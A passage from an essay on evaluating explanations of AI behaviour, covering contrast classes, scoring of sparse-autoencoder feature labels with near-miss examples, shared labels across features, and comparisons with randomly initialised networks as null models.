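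The scoring rule still excludes a lot, since it implies that someone with five years in a job and one missed payment gets the loan, while someone with four years and one missed payment does not. Räz himself notes that a complete account of a model's behaviour entails the answers to specific counterfactual questions. His example is a good objection to the view that every explanation answers "why P rather than Q?", but an explanation can exclude rivals without doing so. A bare statement of the applicant's data is a harder case. It rules out a clerical error, but it would be true whatever the model did with the data. She is entitled to it, and it may be all she needs if the error was in the data, but by the criterion it is not yet a good explanation of the refusal.

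### Incompatible answers to the same question

Most of these difficulties go away if an explanation only has to rule out incompatible answers to the same question. An induction head's other outputs don't answer why it produced this one. The missed payment and the debt can both be causes, so neither has to exclude the other. The five rows of the table, however, do exclude one another.

However, the restriction can be too lenient on vague explanations. "Famous landmark" and "Golden Gate Bridge" are both true of what activates the bridge feature, so a tester would never have to compare the vague label with the specific one. The labels become incompatible only if each means "this and nothing narrower or broader". Explanations seldom state their limits this way, so a tester has to get the author to specify them.

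The requirement also needs an account of what counts as an answer. In Kitcher's summary, van Fraassen defined a why-question by a topic, a contrast class and a relevance relation, which determines what would answer the question. Van Fraassen placed no limits on the relevance relation, and Kitcher and Wesley Salmon showed that any truth could then explain any other. "Paris is in France" would explain the refused loan if someone chose a relation that links those two statements. For AI behaviour, the obvious limit is that an answer must cite something that helped to cause the output. With that addition the requirement seems defensible, although it then relies partly on causation.

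### Excluding much and explaining little

Each feature in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary has a number that distinguishes it from all the others. In the dictionary of 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, an eight-digit number (about 25 bits) is enough to identify any one feature. An English label can hardly be more discriminating, and some features share a label. But the number doesn't explain the feature, because it contains no information about which texts activate it.

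The number rules out no outcomes, so one might also require an explanation to rule some out, but that is still not enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe what they call the straightforward explanation of an output, a record of every calculation the network performed on that input. Such a record is always available, and it formally proves that the network gives this output for this input. They do not think it is usually a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

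Shorter arguments can fail too, as two old examples in Kitcher's essay show. In one, a magician casts a spell on some table salt, and the salt dissolves in water. Since all hexed salt dissolves in water, one can deduce the result, but the spell had nothing to do with it. In the other, one can calculate the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow and the elevation of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Similarly, if a chatbot apologises only when it has refused a request, one can infer the refusal from the apology, but the apology doesn't explain why the chatbot refused.

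Comparing each explanation with a better rival would expose both mistakes. To test the rival that salt dissolves with or without a spell, someone can put ordinary salt in water and see that it dissolves. To test the rival that the pole determines the shadow, someone can shine a lamp from lower down, which lengthens the shadow without changing the pole's height. Kitcher hoped to get the direction of explanation from unification alone, but Gijsbers argues that he cannot. Changing one thing and observing the other is a more reliable way to find that direction.

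A false explanation can also rule out many alternatives. "The model refused her because her surname begins with W and she applied on a Thursday" rules out far more than "because she missed a payment". Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish accuracy from precision. Accuracy is the probability that an explanation gave to what happened. Precision is the average log-probability that it gives to outcomes if it is true, so it measures how tightly the predictions cluster. An explanation that gives a refusal a probability of 0.99 has a precision of about −0.08 bits, while one that gives it 0.5 has a lower precision of −1 bit. These figures stay the same if the model then approves the loan, so a false explanation can still be very precise. Specific explanations may even mislead a reader more than vague ones.

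### The best of a bad lot

An explanation can be better than every rival in its contrast class and still be false, because the true explanation may not have occurred to anyone. Van Fraassen made this objection to inferring that the best available explanation is true, since it may only be the best of a bad lot. The objection also counts against the idea that discriminativeness is sufficient for a good explanation.

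The size of the problem depends on how likely it is that someone has missed an explanation. Suppose the auditor gives a probability of 0.3 to the explanation that the model penalises the applicant's own postcode, 0.3 to the explanation that it penalises poor districts, and 0.4 to something she hasn't thought of. She swaps the postcode for that of an equally poor district, and the refusal becomes an approval. As before, this result had a probability of 0.9 under the first explanation and 0.1 under the second. She can't say how probable it was under the unknown explanation. If that probability was zero, her probability for the first explanation should rise to 0.9. If it was one, her probability for the first explanation should rise only to 0.39.

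Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a relevant argument, though for a different purpose. They adapt the "no miracles" argument for scientific realism, which holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. If an explanation correctly predicts a network's activations at each layer, and those activations behave as representations should when researchers intervene on them, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation did not approximately match the network's own computation. This argument has some force, because an unknown rival explanation would have to make the same predictions at every layer, not just for the output. But it works only when the tests are demanding, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the significance levels used in practice may provide much too weak evidence.

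A related worry is who chooses the contrast class. The bank would rather compare the applicant with people who only just passed than explain why it uses this model. Räz warns that a contrast narrows the acceptable answers and may leave out what needs explaining. If the applicant asks only which changes to her application would have got her the loan, the answer won't address whether the bank should have used a different model, which might be the better question for her to ask. No formula for discriminativeness can settle which contrast to use. The people who will rely on an explanation should at least be able to add alternatives to the contrast class, particularly any that would lead them to act differently.

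### What it costs to exclude more

Larger contrast classes tend to require longer explanations. Ruling out rival targets adds little length, since a vocabulary of 20,000 words yields 400 million two-word phrases, more than enough to give each of 34 million features its own. Ruling out rival explanations takes more work, because each may need its own clause and test. The full history of an output, including the training data, would exclude nearly every alternative, but it would be as little use to a reader as a printout of the weights. Shortening it means leaving things out or distorting them. The shortened version can mislead a layperson who isn't told how it differs from the full history, but telling her may overload her again. Räz suggests having an expert explain the differences that matter for her purposes, which is better but requires an expert's time.

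Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour compact proofs, a technique that makes the trade-off between accuracy and length measurable. A researcher turns an explanation into a program that proves a lower bound on the model's performance. The bound should be as close as possible to the true figure and take as little computation as possible to prove. Checking every input gives a tight bound but saves no computation, whereas an explanation that captures the model's mechanism allows a tight bound from a shorter proof. Nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models this way.

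### Beating a narrator

Wang offers a more practical way to decide which rivals to include. Here too, language models explain human decisions, so the system that writes the explanation did not make the choice. Wang separates three achievements that researchers tend to conflate: predicting what people choose, writing plausible reasons for it, and explaining it. A system could manage the first two by making a prediction and passing it to a narrator that writes a matching reason. Other weak rivals write reasons for a choice they already know, repeat textbook psychology, or produce whatever a judge finds most convincing. Wang argues that a model deserves credit for explanation only if its account succeeds where such rivals would fail.

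Suppose a language model correctly predicts that a woman will turn down a bet and attributes this to loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more keenly than gains. Anyone who already knew the predicted choice could write the same rationale, so neither the correct prediction nor the convincing rationale is evidence that the model can explain her choice. Wang recommends experiments that test the stated cause, such as changing the point from which people count gains and losses. A researcher could give the woman £100 and offer her a coin toss to win £110 or lose £100. Another time, the researcher could let her choose between £100 for certain and a coin toss for £210 or nothing. The final amounts are the same, but only the first version involves a loss. If she refuses the toss in the first version and takes it in the second, loss aversion can account for the difference, but a general dislike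 of risky final amounts cannot. It would also help to show the language model the opposite choice and check whether it justifies that one just as fluently.

Wang's position paper reports no experiment showing how many current systems would pass. It also sets no numerical threshold, because claims about attention and claims about loss aversion need different tests. It requires a study to rule out only the weaker alternatives that the study's own design makes plausible. This gives the explanation's author less freedom to choose alternatives that are easy to rule out. It doesn't solve the "bad lot" problem, in which every explanation considered is wrong. Some researchers would reply that a rationale is an explanation if it helps someone understand or contest a decision. Wang agrees that such help is valuable but distinguishes it from identifying what produced the decision.

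Even when a model made the decision, the narrator's ability to justify either outcome could explain a rationale's persuasiveness equally well. A bank could test this by giving one language model the refused application and another the same application marked "approved", and asking each for the reason. If the two rationales are equally persuasive, their persuasiveness is no evidence about why the lending model refused. Unlike Wang's researchers, the bank can also rerun the lending model on the same application with one item changed.

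### Falsifiability as an entry requirement

Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks through their internal causes, only if it rules out some outcomes. It must be falsifiable, which means that it yields testable predictions. It must also concern the network itself rather than the wider software around it, refer to real entities, and trace a causal chain without gaps. They call explanations that meet these conditions valid, and then judge how good they are by properties such as simplicity and success on new data.

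The other conditions rule out several of the cases that exclusion alone allows. The hexed salt explanation has no causal chain from the spell to the dissolving. The explanation that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it does have a causal chain, but the aether doesn't exist. Falsifiability is a weaker requirement than Wang's, because an explanation can make a testable prediction that all its rivals also make.

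Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore add Deutsch's demand that an explanation be hard to vary, and give it a formula. They score each explanation E by

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is its accuracy and k(E) its complexity. To pass, the explanation must sit at a local maximum of this score, so that no small edit makes it fit better without costing at least as much in complexity. They doubt that explanations built from sparse autoencoders always pass, because some active features have little effect on what the model does, and a researcher could alter those parts of the account almost freely.

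An explanation at a local maximum is better than any that a few edits would produce, but a completely different explanation may score higher. For example, two research teams have given inconsistent accounts of how a network performs the same algorithmic task, and both appear valid. Polishing either account would not show which one is right, because that requires finding an observation that the two accounts predict differently.

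## Feature labels and the examples they must separate

The label "famous landmark" would pass a judge model's test for the Golden Gate Bridge feature if the texts that don't activate the feature were all recipes. Many published scores for feature labels come from tests not much harder than this.

### How a label is written

Because there are millions of features to label, researchers leave most of the labelling to language models. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline for this. It runs the model being studied on 10 million tokens of text and records where each feature is active. For each feature, it then picks 40 passages of 32 tokens, marks the tokens on which the feature was active, and lists how strong the activation was. Another language model, the explainer, writes the label from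 these passages. One feature's passages included "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and the explainer described it as responding to prepositions and verbs of movement or change, often a return or reversal. The researchers estimate that labelling a million features this way would cost about $200.

The choice of passages affects the label. An explainer given only the passages with the strongest activations tends to write a concise label that fails on weaker ones, while one given passages from the whole range may write a label that is too broad. In both cases the feature is active on every passage, so the passages don't show where the pattern ends.

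### Simulation, detection, fuzzing and intervention

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI devised the original scoring method, simulation, in 2023 and used it on single neurons in GPT-2, a small language model. GPT-4 read a label and a text and predicted how active the neuron would be at each token. The score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Because simulation is expensive, testers usually ran it on a small set of texts, some with the strongest activations and some chosen at random. Paulo and colleagues estimated that, with the same judge model, simulating one token at a time would cost $18,700 per 100,000 features, while their own method, detection, would cost $588.

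In detection, the judge model reads the label and several passages and decides which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passages are marked, and the judge decides whether those tokens activated the feature. A label that gives the right words but leaves out their context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so it helps to run both. When people rated 81 labels, their ratings agreed best with fuzzing (rank correlation 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). But the raters judged how well a label fitted a given passage, which rewards a label more for covering the feature's texts than for excluding others.

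Some features are easier to describe by their effects. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words to do with reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple pattern. For such features they proposed intervention scoring. The model continues a prompt twice, once normally and once while the researchers alter the feature, and the judge estimates how probable the label is after reading each continuation. The score is

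S = average of [ log p(label | altered text) − log p(label | normal text) ]

over many prompts. If the label is 20 times as probable after the altered text, that prompt contributes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. Altering a feature more strongly makes its effect easier to describe, so scores are comparable only between interventions of equal strength. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, which suggests that some features that look meaningless from their inputs have a describable effect.

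The formula compares the altered model only with the unaltered one. If two features both make the model write about reputation, one in business news and the other in gossip, the label "reputation" could score well for both. Paulo and colleagues did check that real labels score higher than labels assigned at random, but that is an easy test to pass.

### "Stop" after "don't" or "won't"

In a July 2024 post, EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, discussed the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "stop" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow.

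Suppose a tester scores these labels by detection on 10 passages that activate the feature, five with "don't stop" and five with "won't stop", and on 10 random passages that don't activate it. This design is common, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of how labelling pipeline details affect scores, also used 10 random non-activating sentences per feature. The random passages are about frozen pizza or school enrolment, and none contains "stop". Given the label "stop", a competent judge model accepts all 10 activating passages and rejects the other 10, so the label scores 100%.

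Now the tester replaces the random passages with near misses such as "the bus stop was empty" and "please stop shouting". With the same label, the judge accepts all 20 passages, and the score falls to 50%, no better than chance.

| Label | Score with random passages | Score with near misses |
|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 100% | 50% |
| "stop" after "don't" | 75% | 75% |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100% | 100% |

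Recall and precision measure these errors. Recall is the share of activating passages that the label covers, and precision is the share of covered passages that activate the feature. (This is the usual meaning of "precision" in classification, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the word for how tightly predictions cluster.) On the set with near misses, "stop" has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, while the narrow label, "'stop' after 'don't'", has a recall of 50% and a precision of 100%. A tester who relied on random passages would find the narrow label's fault but not the broad one's, and so would prefer "stop" to the narrow label and have no reason to prefer the correct label to "stop".

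Fuzzing wouldn't catch the broad label either. In EleutherAI's version, the wrong marks fall on other words in the activating passages, so the label "stop" is enough to tell that a mark on "stop" is right and a mark on "shouting" is wrong.

A larger random sample would eventually help. Suppose that 1,000 of a million passages contain "stop", and that 50 of those have it after "don't" or "won't". The label's true precision is then 5%, but a sample of 10 random non-activating passages has only about a 1% chance of including any of the 950 near misses. Checking all million passages by detection would cost about $59 for this one feature at Paulo and colleagues' prices, which is too expensive to repeat for a dictionary of millions of features.

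Testing a label on near misses takes much less work, but the score doesn't show how precise the label is in ordinary text. The label "stop" would score 50% on near misses whether its precision in ordinary text was 5% or 95%. If nearly every "stop" in the texts came after "don't", the label would still be too broad, but it would rarely mislead a reader. To find out how often a label will mislead a reader, a tester also needs to estimate how common the near misses are.

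### Scores that overlook a bad label

Some scoring methods barely penalise a bad label, even on a representative sample. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with a neuron that responds to pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall gives a perfect score to "pet" but also to "animal", which is too broad, while precision gives one to "pet" but also to "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow. Of the three measures they compare, only intersection over union (IoU) gives a perfect score to "pet" alone. IoU divides the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron by the number that do either.

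Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests for scoring methods. The missing-labels test randomly removes half of the correct set of examples, as if the label were too narrow. The extra-labels test doubles the correct set by adding random examples, as if the label were too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests. The researchers required a fall of more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of neurons, both on real neurons from vision and language models and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly.

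Five of 18 scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall), and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall failed the extra-labels test on every neuron. A common kind of human study has the same weakness. Raters see only the inputs that activate a neuron most and say whether the label fits them, which measures only recall.

Most of the failures came from rare features. When a neuron was active on more than 10% of inputs, every score except recall detected the extra labels. But sparse autoencoders produce features that are active on a tiny fraction of texts. In the example, 50 of the million passages activate the feature. The table shows several scores for a label that covers 50 extra passages, as in the extra-labels test, and for one that covers all 950 near misses, as "stop" does. A perfect label would score 1 on each.

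| Score | 50 extra passages | 950 extra passages ("stop") |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.99995 | 0.99905 |
| AUC | 0.99998 | 0.9995 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.22 |

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that the judge ranks a random activating passage above a random non-activating one, with ties counting as half. Since 999,000 of the non-activating passages don't contain "stop", the judge nearly always ranks the pair correctly, and the 950 near misses barely lower the AUC. F1 and IoU ignore passages that neither fit the label nor activate the feature, so the many irrelevant passages don't inflate these scores.

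Even a sound score can become unreliable because of how inputs are sampled. Correlation passed both tests when Oikarinen and colleagues sampled inputs uniformly. It failed the extra-labels test when they took 25 inputs from the most activating 0.2% and 25 at random, to imitate the mixture used for simulation. With that mixture, adding extra labels lowered the score for only 60% of real neurons. A sample of 25 random passages would have about a 2% chance of including a near miss for "stop", so the broad label would usually look perfect. On neurons whose function was already known, correlation also identified the right labels much better with uniform sampling (0.88, where 1 is perfect) than with the mixture (0.66).

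Passing the two tests is necessary for a good metric, as Oikarinen and colleagues say, but not sufficient. F1 passes both, yet it would still give the label "stop" a perfect score of 1 on 10 activating passages and 10 random ones.

### Finding near misses

A person can easily think of near misses for "stop", but a pipeline has to find them for millions of features. EleutherAI suggested using neighbouring features, which have similar directions and so often respond to similar things. A text that activates a neighbour but not the feature itself is therefore likely to be a near miss. However, neighbours are often active together, and EleutherAI's early version did not fully account for this.

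Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, searched for sentences that do not activate a feature but are close in meaning to sentences that do. They reported that labels from existing methods tend to be too broad and that these close negatives refute them more effectively. They also had the explainer revise its labels in steps, and they replaced the single description with a structured list of components because one feature may respond to several unrelated things.

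In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) pair each image that strongly activates a unit with the most similar image whose activation is below the unit's average. In one case, nearly all the strongest images showed a spider on a web, and existing methods chose the label "spider" or "garden spider". The similar images with low activation showed spiders and insects without webs. Comparing the two sets gave the label "spider web", and images generated from it activated the unit much more strongly than images generated from the existing methods' labels.

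They also gave both sets of images to models that write labels. On average, 529 of the 600 labels for 200 features were distinct, compared with 390 when the models were given only activating images. The correlation between the labels and real activations improved for all but one of the models, by over 18% in the best case. They also developed a separate method that subtracts what the two sets have in common before choosing a label. In one image classifier, pictures generated from the chosen labels activated the unit to 34% of its maximum on average, compared with 28% for a similar method without the subtraction.

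A third measure, the AUC for telling these generated pictures from random photographs, hardly changed when near misses were used to write the candidate labels. With the subtraction method, it rose from 0.89 to 0.90. This is unsurprising, because random photographs rarely contain near misses such as a spider without a web.

Near misses can also lead to worse labels. For a unit that responds to elephants, the near misses were other animals from the same habitat. Subtracting them removed most of what makes an elephant an animal, and the method chose "elephant tree", which is a plant. Halving the subtraction gave "African elephant". In a model for skin cancer, the two sets of images were so alike (an average similarity of 0.96) that full subtraction did worse than the older method when both used the basic vocabulary. So a near miss should lack what activates the feature and share everything else,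 but a pipeline can't ensure this unless what activates the feature is already known.

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of near miss, a label that sounds right but fails. An explainer model proposes several labels for a feature, and another model writes texts to match each one. If none of the texts for a plausible label activates the feature much, that label becomes a negative example in further training. On the website Neuronpedia, one feature in Google's open model Gemma 2 9B had the label "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", but a text written from this label did not activate it at all. The new explainer described the feature as references to the Dart programming language and some of its libraries, and a text written from that description activated it strongly.

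In one layer of that model, 46% of the texts written from the new labels activated their features, compared with 21% for Neuronpedia's default labels and 39% for GPT-5's. But narrow labels have an advantage on this test. Every text written from "'stop' after 'don't'" would activate the "stop" feature, so the test would not show that the label omits "won't". Oikarinen and colleagues make the same objection to scores based on generated inputs. On a measure of how well labels capture activating inputs, the new labels lost their advantage over GPT-5's, scoring 77.3 against 77.0 in that layer and 84.3 against 86.3 in another.

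Near misses are even more important for labels that name abstract abilities. A feature that is active whenever a model reasons could be responding to the word "therefore". To test this, someone could add "therefore" to a shopping list, remove it from an argument without changing the logic, and see which change affects the feature. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* reports that, in the settings it covers, sparse autoencoders can favour simple patterns that merely occur alongside reasoning.

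### One label for 101 features

A label that has passed a test with near misses may still describe other features equally well. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, counted how often this happens in a public set of 722 features from two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. Experts had labelled these features by hand for a project by Marks and colleagues on how features work together in circuits. They used only 235 different labels, and "plural nouns" alone described 101 features. Of all the features, 82.1% shared their label with at least one other, and 40.3% shared it with at least nine others.

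To measure how far a label identifies its feature, McCann uses what information theory calls mutual information. If there are N features, and nₐ of them have label a, the resolution of the labels is

I(F; A) = log₂ N − Σₐ (nₐ / N) log₂ nₐ

Here log₂ N is the number of bits needed to identify one feature, and the sum is the average number of bits still needed once its label is known. If four features are labelled "he", "she", "plural nouns" and "plural nouns", identifying one without its label takes two bits. No more bits are needed after the label "he" or "she", but one more is needed after "plural nouns" because two features share it. Half of the features have that label, so the average is 0.5 bits and the resolution is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits.

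Identifying one of the 722 features takes 9.50 bits, and the labels provide 6.65 of them, or 70%. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven features. Individual features vary widely around this average, since 129 have a unique label and 101 share the label "plural nouns".

Ordinary scoring cannot detect the problem, and McCann gives a short proof for the extreme case. If two features are active on exactly the same texts and have the same label, any score based on the label and the activations must be the same for both. A shared label would be correct in this case, because no description of the activating texts could tell the features apart. The argument is more worrying when the features only partly overlap. The label "plural nouns" could then score 0.95 for both without showing how they differ.

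McCann proposes a discrimination score to reveal such differences. For a feature f, one finds the k features that are active on the most similar sets of texts. For each neighbour g, one draws a text t⁺ that activates f but not g, and a text t⁻ that activates g but not f. The judge model reads the label of f and estimates how likely each text is to activate the feature. The score is the share of pairs in which it rates t⁺ higher:

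S = (1/k) Σ_g P[ J(t⁺, label) > J(t⁻, label) ]

where J is the judge's estimate. Suppose a neighbour of the "stop" feature responds to "stop" in "bus stop". The label "stop" gives the judge little reason to prefer either text, so it should be right about half the time. The label "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" should make it right every time.

This test addresses the right question, but McCann did not run it. The definition would also need some repairs. It counts a tie as a failure, so a judge that gave both texts the same estimate would score 0 instead of the 0.5 McCann expects. A more serious problem arises when every text that activates one feature also activates the other. If g responds to every "stop", no text activates the "stop after don't" feature without also activating g, so there is no t⁺ to draw. This could easily happen with a feature for one landmark and a feature for landmarks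 in general, where a reader might confuse the broad label with the narrow one.

A proposal that takes less work is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. The score for "plural nouns" would fall from 0.95 to about 0.009. But relabelling one of those features "nouns in the plural" would restore its full score without adding any information about the feature.

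### When a shared label is a fault

McCann's percentages depend a lot on the choice of features. A study of circuits concentrates on the features that matter for its chosen tasks, and the 15 most common labels all concern singular and plural forms or the pronouns "he" and "she". A random sample from a dictionary would cover more subjects and would probably contain fewer repeats. But McCann counts "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) as different labels, which makes the labels look more informative than they are. McCann expects labels written by language models to repeat even more often than the experts' labels, but has not measured this.

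McCann lists 470 features from Gemma and 277 from Pythia, with one duplicate. That makes 746 features, not 722, and McCann doesn't account for the other 24. They are too few to change the general picture, but they make the exact percentages less certain.

Of the 106 labels shared by multiple features, 60 occur in at least two layers. A model has to carry the information that "dogs" is plural through many layers to choose "are" over "is", so one would expect several layers to have a feature for plural nouns. McCann concedes that such repetition may be harmless and even informative about the model. Adding the layer to the label would separate these features without changing the description.

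However, location does not fully distinguish features with the same label. McCann's text gives 18 layers for the "plural nouns" features, while the accompanying table counts 18 combinations of layer and component. By the table's count, location supplies at most log₂ 18, or 4.2 bits, of the 6.7 bits needed to pick out one of the 101 features, and at least one location must contain six or more of them. Ten features labelled "she" share a single location, and nine labelled "he" also share a single location. Some of the experts' notes suggest details that the short labels left out, such as that one "plural nouns" feature was active in algebra and another in several languages.

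Whether the omission is a fault depends on how the reader will use the label. An auditor who only wants to know whether the model has registered a plural can accept any of the 101. An engineer who plans to switch one feature off needs to know how it differs from the others, because the others may still produce the same effect. The label is at fault if it omits a difference that matters for the reader's purpose. If the features respond to the same things and have the same effects, the shared label is correct.

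Sometimes the problem lies in the features themselves. For *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained autoencoders on the same activations from different random starting points. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features with the largest effect on the model's predictions had no match in another run. The main cause was a single direction that dominates the activations, which each run split up differently. Handling that direction separately made the most important features much more repeatable, but across whole dictionaries only 44% to 68% of features recurred. If a feature appears in only one run, even a precise label for it may describe an accident of training.

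### Diagnosing a faulty pipeline

A bad score can't show whether the label or the feature is at fault. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that helps people find out. For each feature, it shows the activating texts, labels from three explainers, and three scores for each label. Users first compare pairs of similar features to see whether the autoencoder has split one concept arbitrarily. They then decide whether the labels fit the texts and, if not, whether the explainers missed a pattern in the wording, missed the context, or had no pattern to find.

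In one pair, the label "references to 'state'" was accurate for a feature that was active only on that word. The other feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state". Each feature looked fine when an expert examined it alone, and the expert noticed the arbitrary boundary between them only when reading the two sets of texts side by side.

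Three experts used the tool on 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma 2 9B. They classed between 45% and 51% as well explained. They attributed most of the failures to features with no coherent pattern, which better labels would not fix. These figures are rough because each expert gave a final verdict by hand on only about 100 features in two hours, and a classifier extended the verdicts to the rest. On a reference set that one of the researchers prepared with help from a language model, the experts' verdicts scored between 0.60 and 0.65 out of 1, but the classifier's scored between 0.23 and 0.29.

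The researchers also tried replacing the experts with cut-offs on the automatic scores. The cut-offs passed 58% of the incoherent features in the reference set as well explained and correctly identified only 10% as incoherent, while the experts' sessions identified 67% to 87%. The comparison is a little unfair because the cut-off for a good label was an average of 0.35, below the 0.5 that the paper gives as chance, and a stricter cut-off would presumably have passed fewer. But the scores measure whether a label separates activating texts from random ones, which a vague label can do even when the feature has no clear meaning. McCann cites evidence that labels can score about as well on networks with random weights as on trained ones.

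Human judges also make mistakes. One expert usually read the explainers' labels before the texts. For a feature labelled "missing", this expert searched the texts for that idea, found few matches and rejected the label, but accepted it after noticing phrases such as "citation omitted". The same expert reversed two other verdicts in a similar way, while the two experts who read the texts first made no such reversals. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend forming a view from the texts before seeing any label.

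### Judging a feature without a label

Testing a feature without its label avoids mistaking a bad label for a bad feature. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) show a person or a language model five passages. Four activate the feature, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. If people can find the intruder, they have recognised some pattern in the other four, even if they can't put it into words.

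Across 56 features from a small language model, people found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. They found it 78% of the time when the passages had the strongest activations. Their success rate was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven. The features ranked in much the same order when Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the task (a correlation of 0.85), so a language model can do most of this testing.

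Paulo and Belrose also tried sets in which all five passages activated the feature, but one did so much more weakly or strongly than the others. If a feature only marks the presence of one concept, the odd one out should be impossible to find. Llama 3.1 70B found it up to 51% of the time when four passages had strong activations and the fifth had a weak one. So strong and weak activations of the same feature often differ in content, and a label that fits the strong ones may not fit the weak ones.

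Example images can also take the place of a label. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) tests visual features by showing GPT-5.6-Terra the images that activate a feature most and asking it to predict which of two other images activates the feature more. Another version of the test adds the images that activate the feature least. These might show that a spider-web feature doesn't respond to snowfields, but they wouldn't separate webs from spiders as near misses do.

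The intruder test has the same limitation. For the "stop" feature, the four activating passages all contain "stop" and the intruder probably doesn't. Someone who noticed only the word would find the intruder without learning that "don't" or "won't" has to come first. An intruder that contains "bus stop" would show whether they had seen the rest of the pattern.

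## Explanations that also fit untrained networks or rival mechanisms

A label can pass a test that includes near misses even if the network never had to learn what the label describes. The word "stop" is part of the input to both trained and untrained networks, so a feature that is active on "stop" may exist in both. To find out whether training produced a feature, researchers need a null model, a comparison system that lacks what the explanation claims to have found. This is usually a network with random weights. Suppose 80% of the labels for a trained network pass some test, and so do 76% of the labels for a random one. A pass then provides only log₂(0.80 / 0.76), or about 0.07 bits, of evidence for a learned feature over one that needs no learning.

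Neuroscientists had a similar problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts a 2009 study in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while it was in an MRI scanner. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity predicted the emotional content of the pictures. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

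The paper proposes a simple check for AI. Researchers apply their method to the trained network and to B random ones, and compute

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are enough for a test at the usual 5% level.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made this comparison for sparse autoencoders. They compared trained Pythia models, which are open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with three untrained versions of each. One was the model before its first training step. The other two had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, except that one of them kept the trained embeddings,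 the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the network.

They also needed to know what a bad score looks like, so they took the trained model and replaced every token's embedding with fresh random noise, giving "stop" a different embedding each time it occurred. No label should work for a feature of this model, because its activations have no stable relation to the text.

The researchers trained autoencoders on the layers of every version, sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, and used Llama 3.1 70B to write the labels and score them by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and untrained versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the untrained versions scored lower than the trained ones. An earlier study of one-layer models also found a clear gap, so the problem may get worse with model size.

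The noise control shows that the scores distinguish a network whose activations depend consistently on the text from one whose activations don't. But the scores don't show that the network learned this dependence.

### What a random network computes

Heap and colleagues consider a reply on behalf of the autoencoders: a random network does compute something, if only something simple, and the autoencoder may be describing it correctly. There is a mathematical reason to take this seriously. Suppose a token's activations x are a sum of a few feature directions dᵢ with strengths zᵢ. Multiplying x by any matrix of weights W gives

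Wx = Σᵢ zᵢ (W dᵢ)

The features keep their strengths and change only in direction, so an autoencoder can still find the same few features. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, and Heap and colleagues found signs in small artificial examples that these steps can make the inputs look even sparser. They leave open how much of their result each effect explains.

On this view, "stop" is a good label for a feature of a random network. It is true and may even separate the feature from its neighbours, but it can't support a claim about training. An auditor who finds a feature labelled "deception" wants to know whether the model has learned something about deceiving people, but even an untrained network could have a feature for the word "lie".

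One measure did separate the networks. For each feature, the researchers looked at how its activation was spread over different tokens in the texts that activated it most. If p_t is the share that falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σ_t p_t log₂ p_t

A feature that is active only on "stop" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if later features are more abstract. In the untrained models it tended to stay low, so their features mostly responded to one token or a few. But the noise control had high entropy throughout, because its features had no fixed relation to any token, so high entropy suggests an abstract feature only when the feature's label also scores well.

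### Choosing the null model

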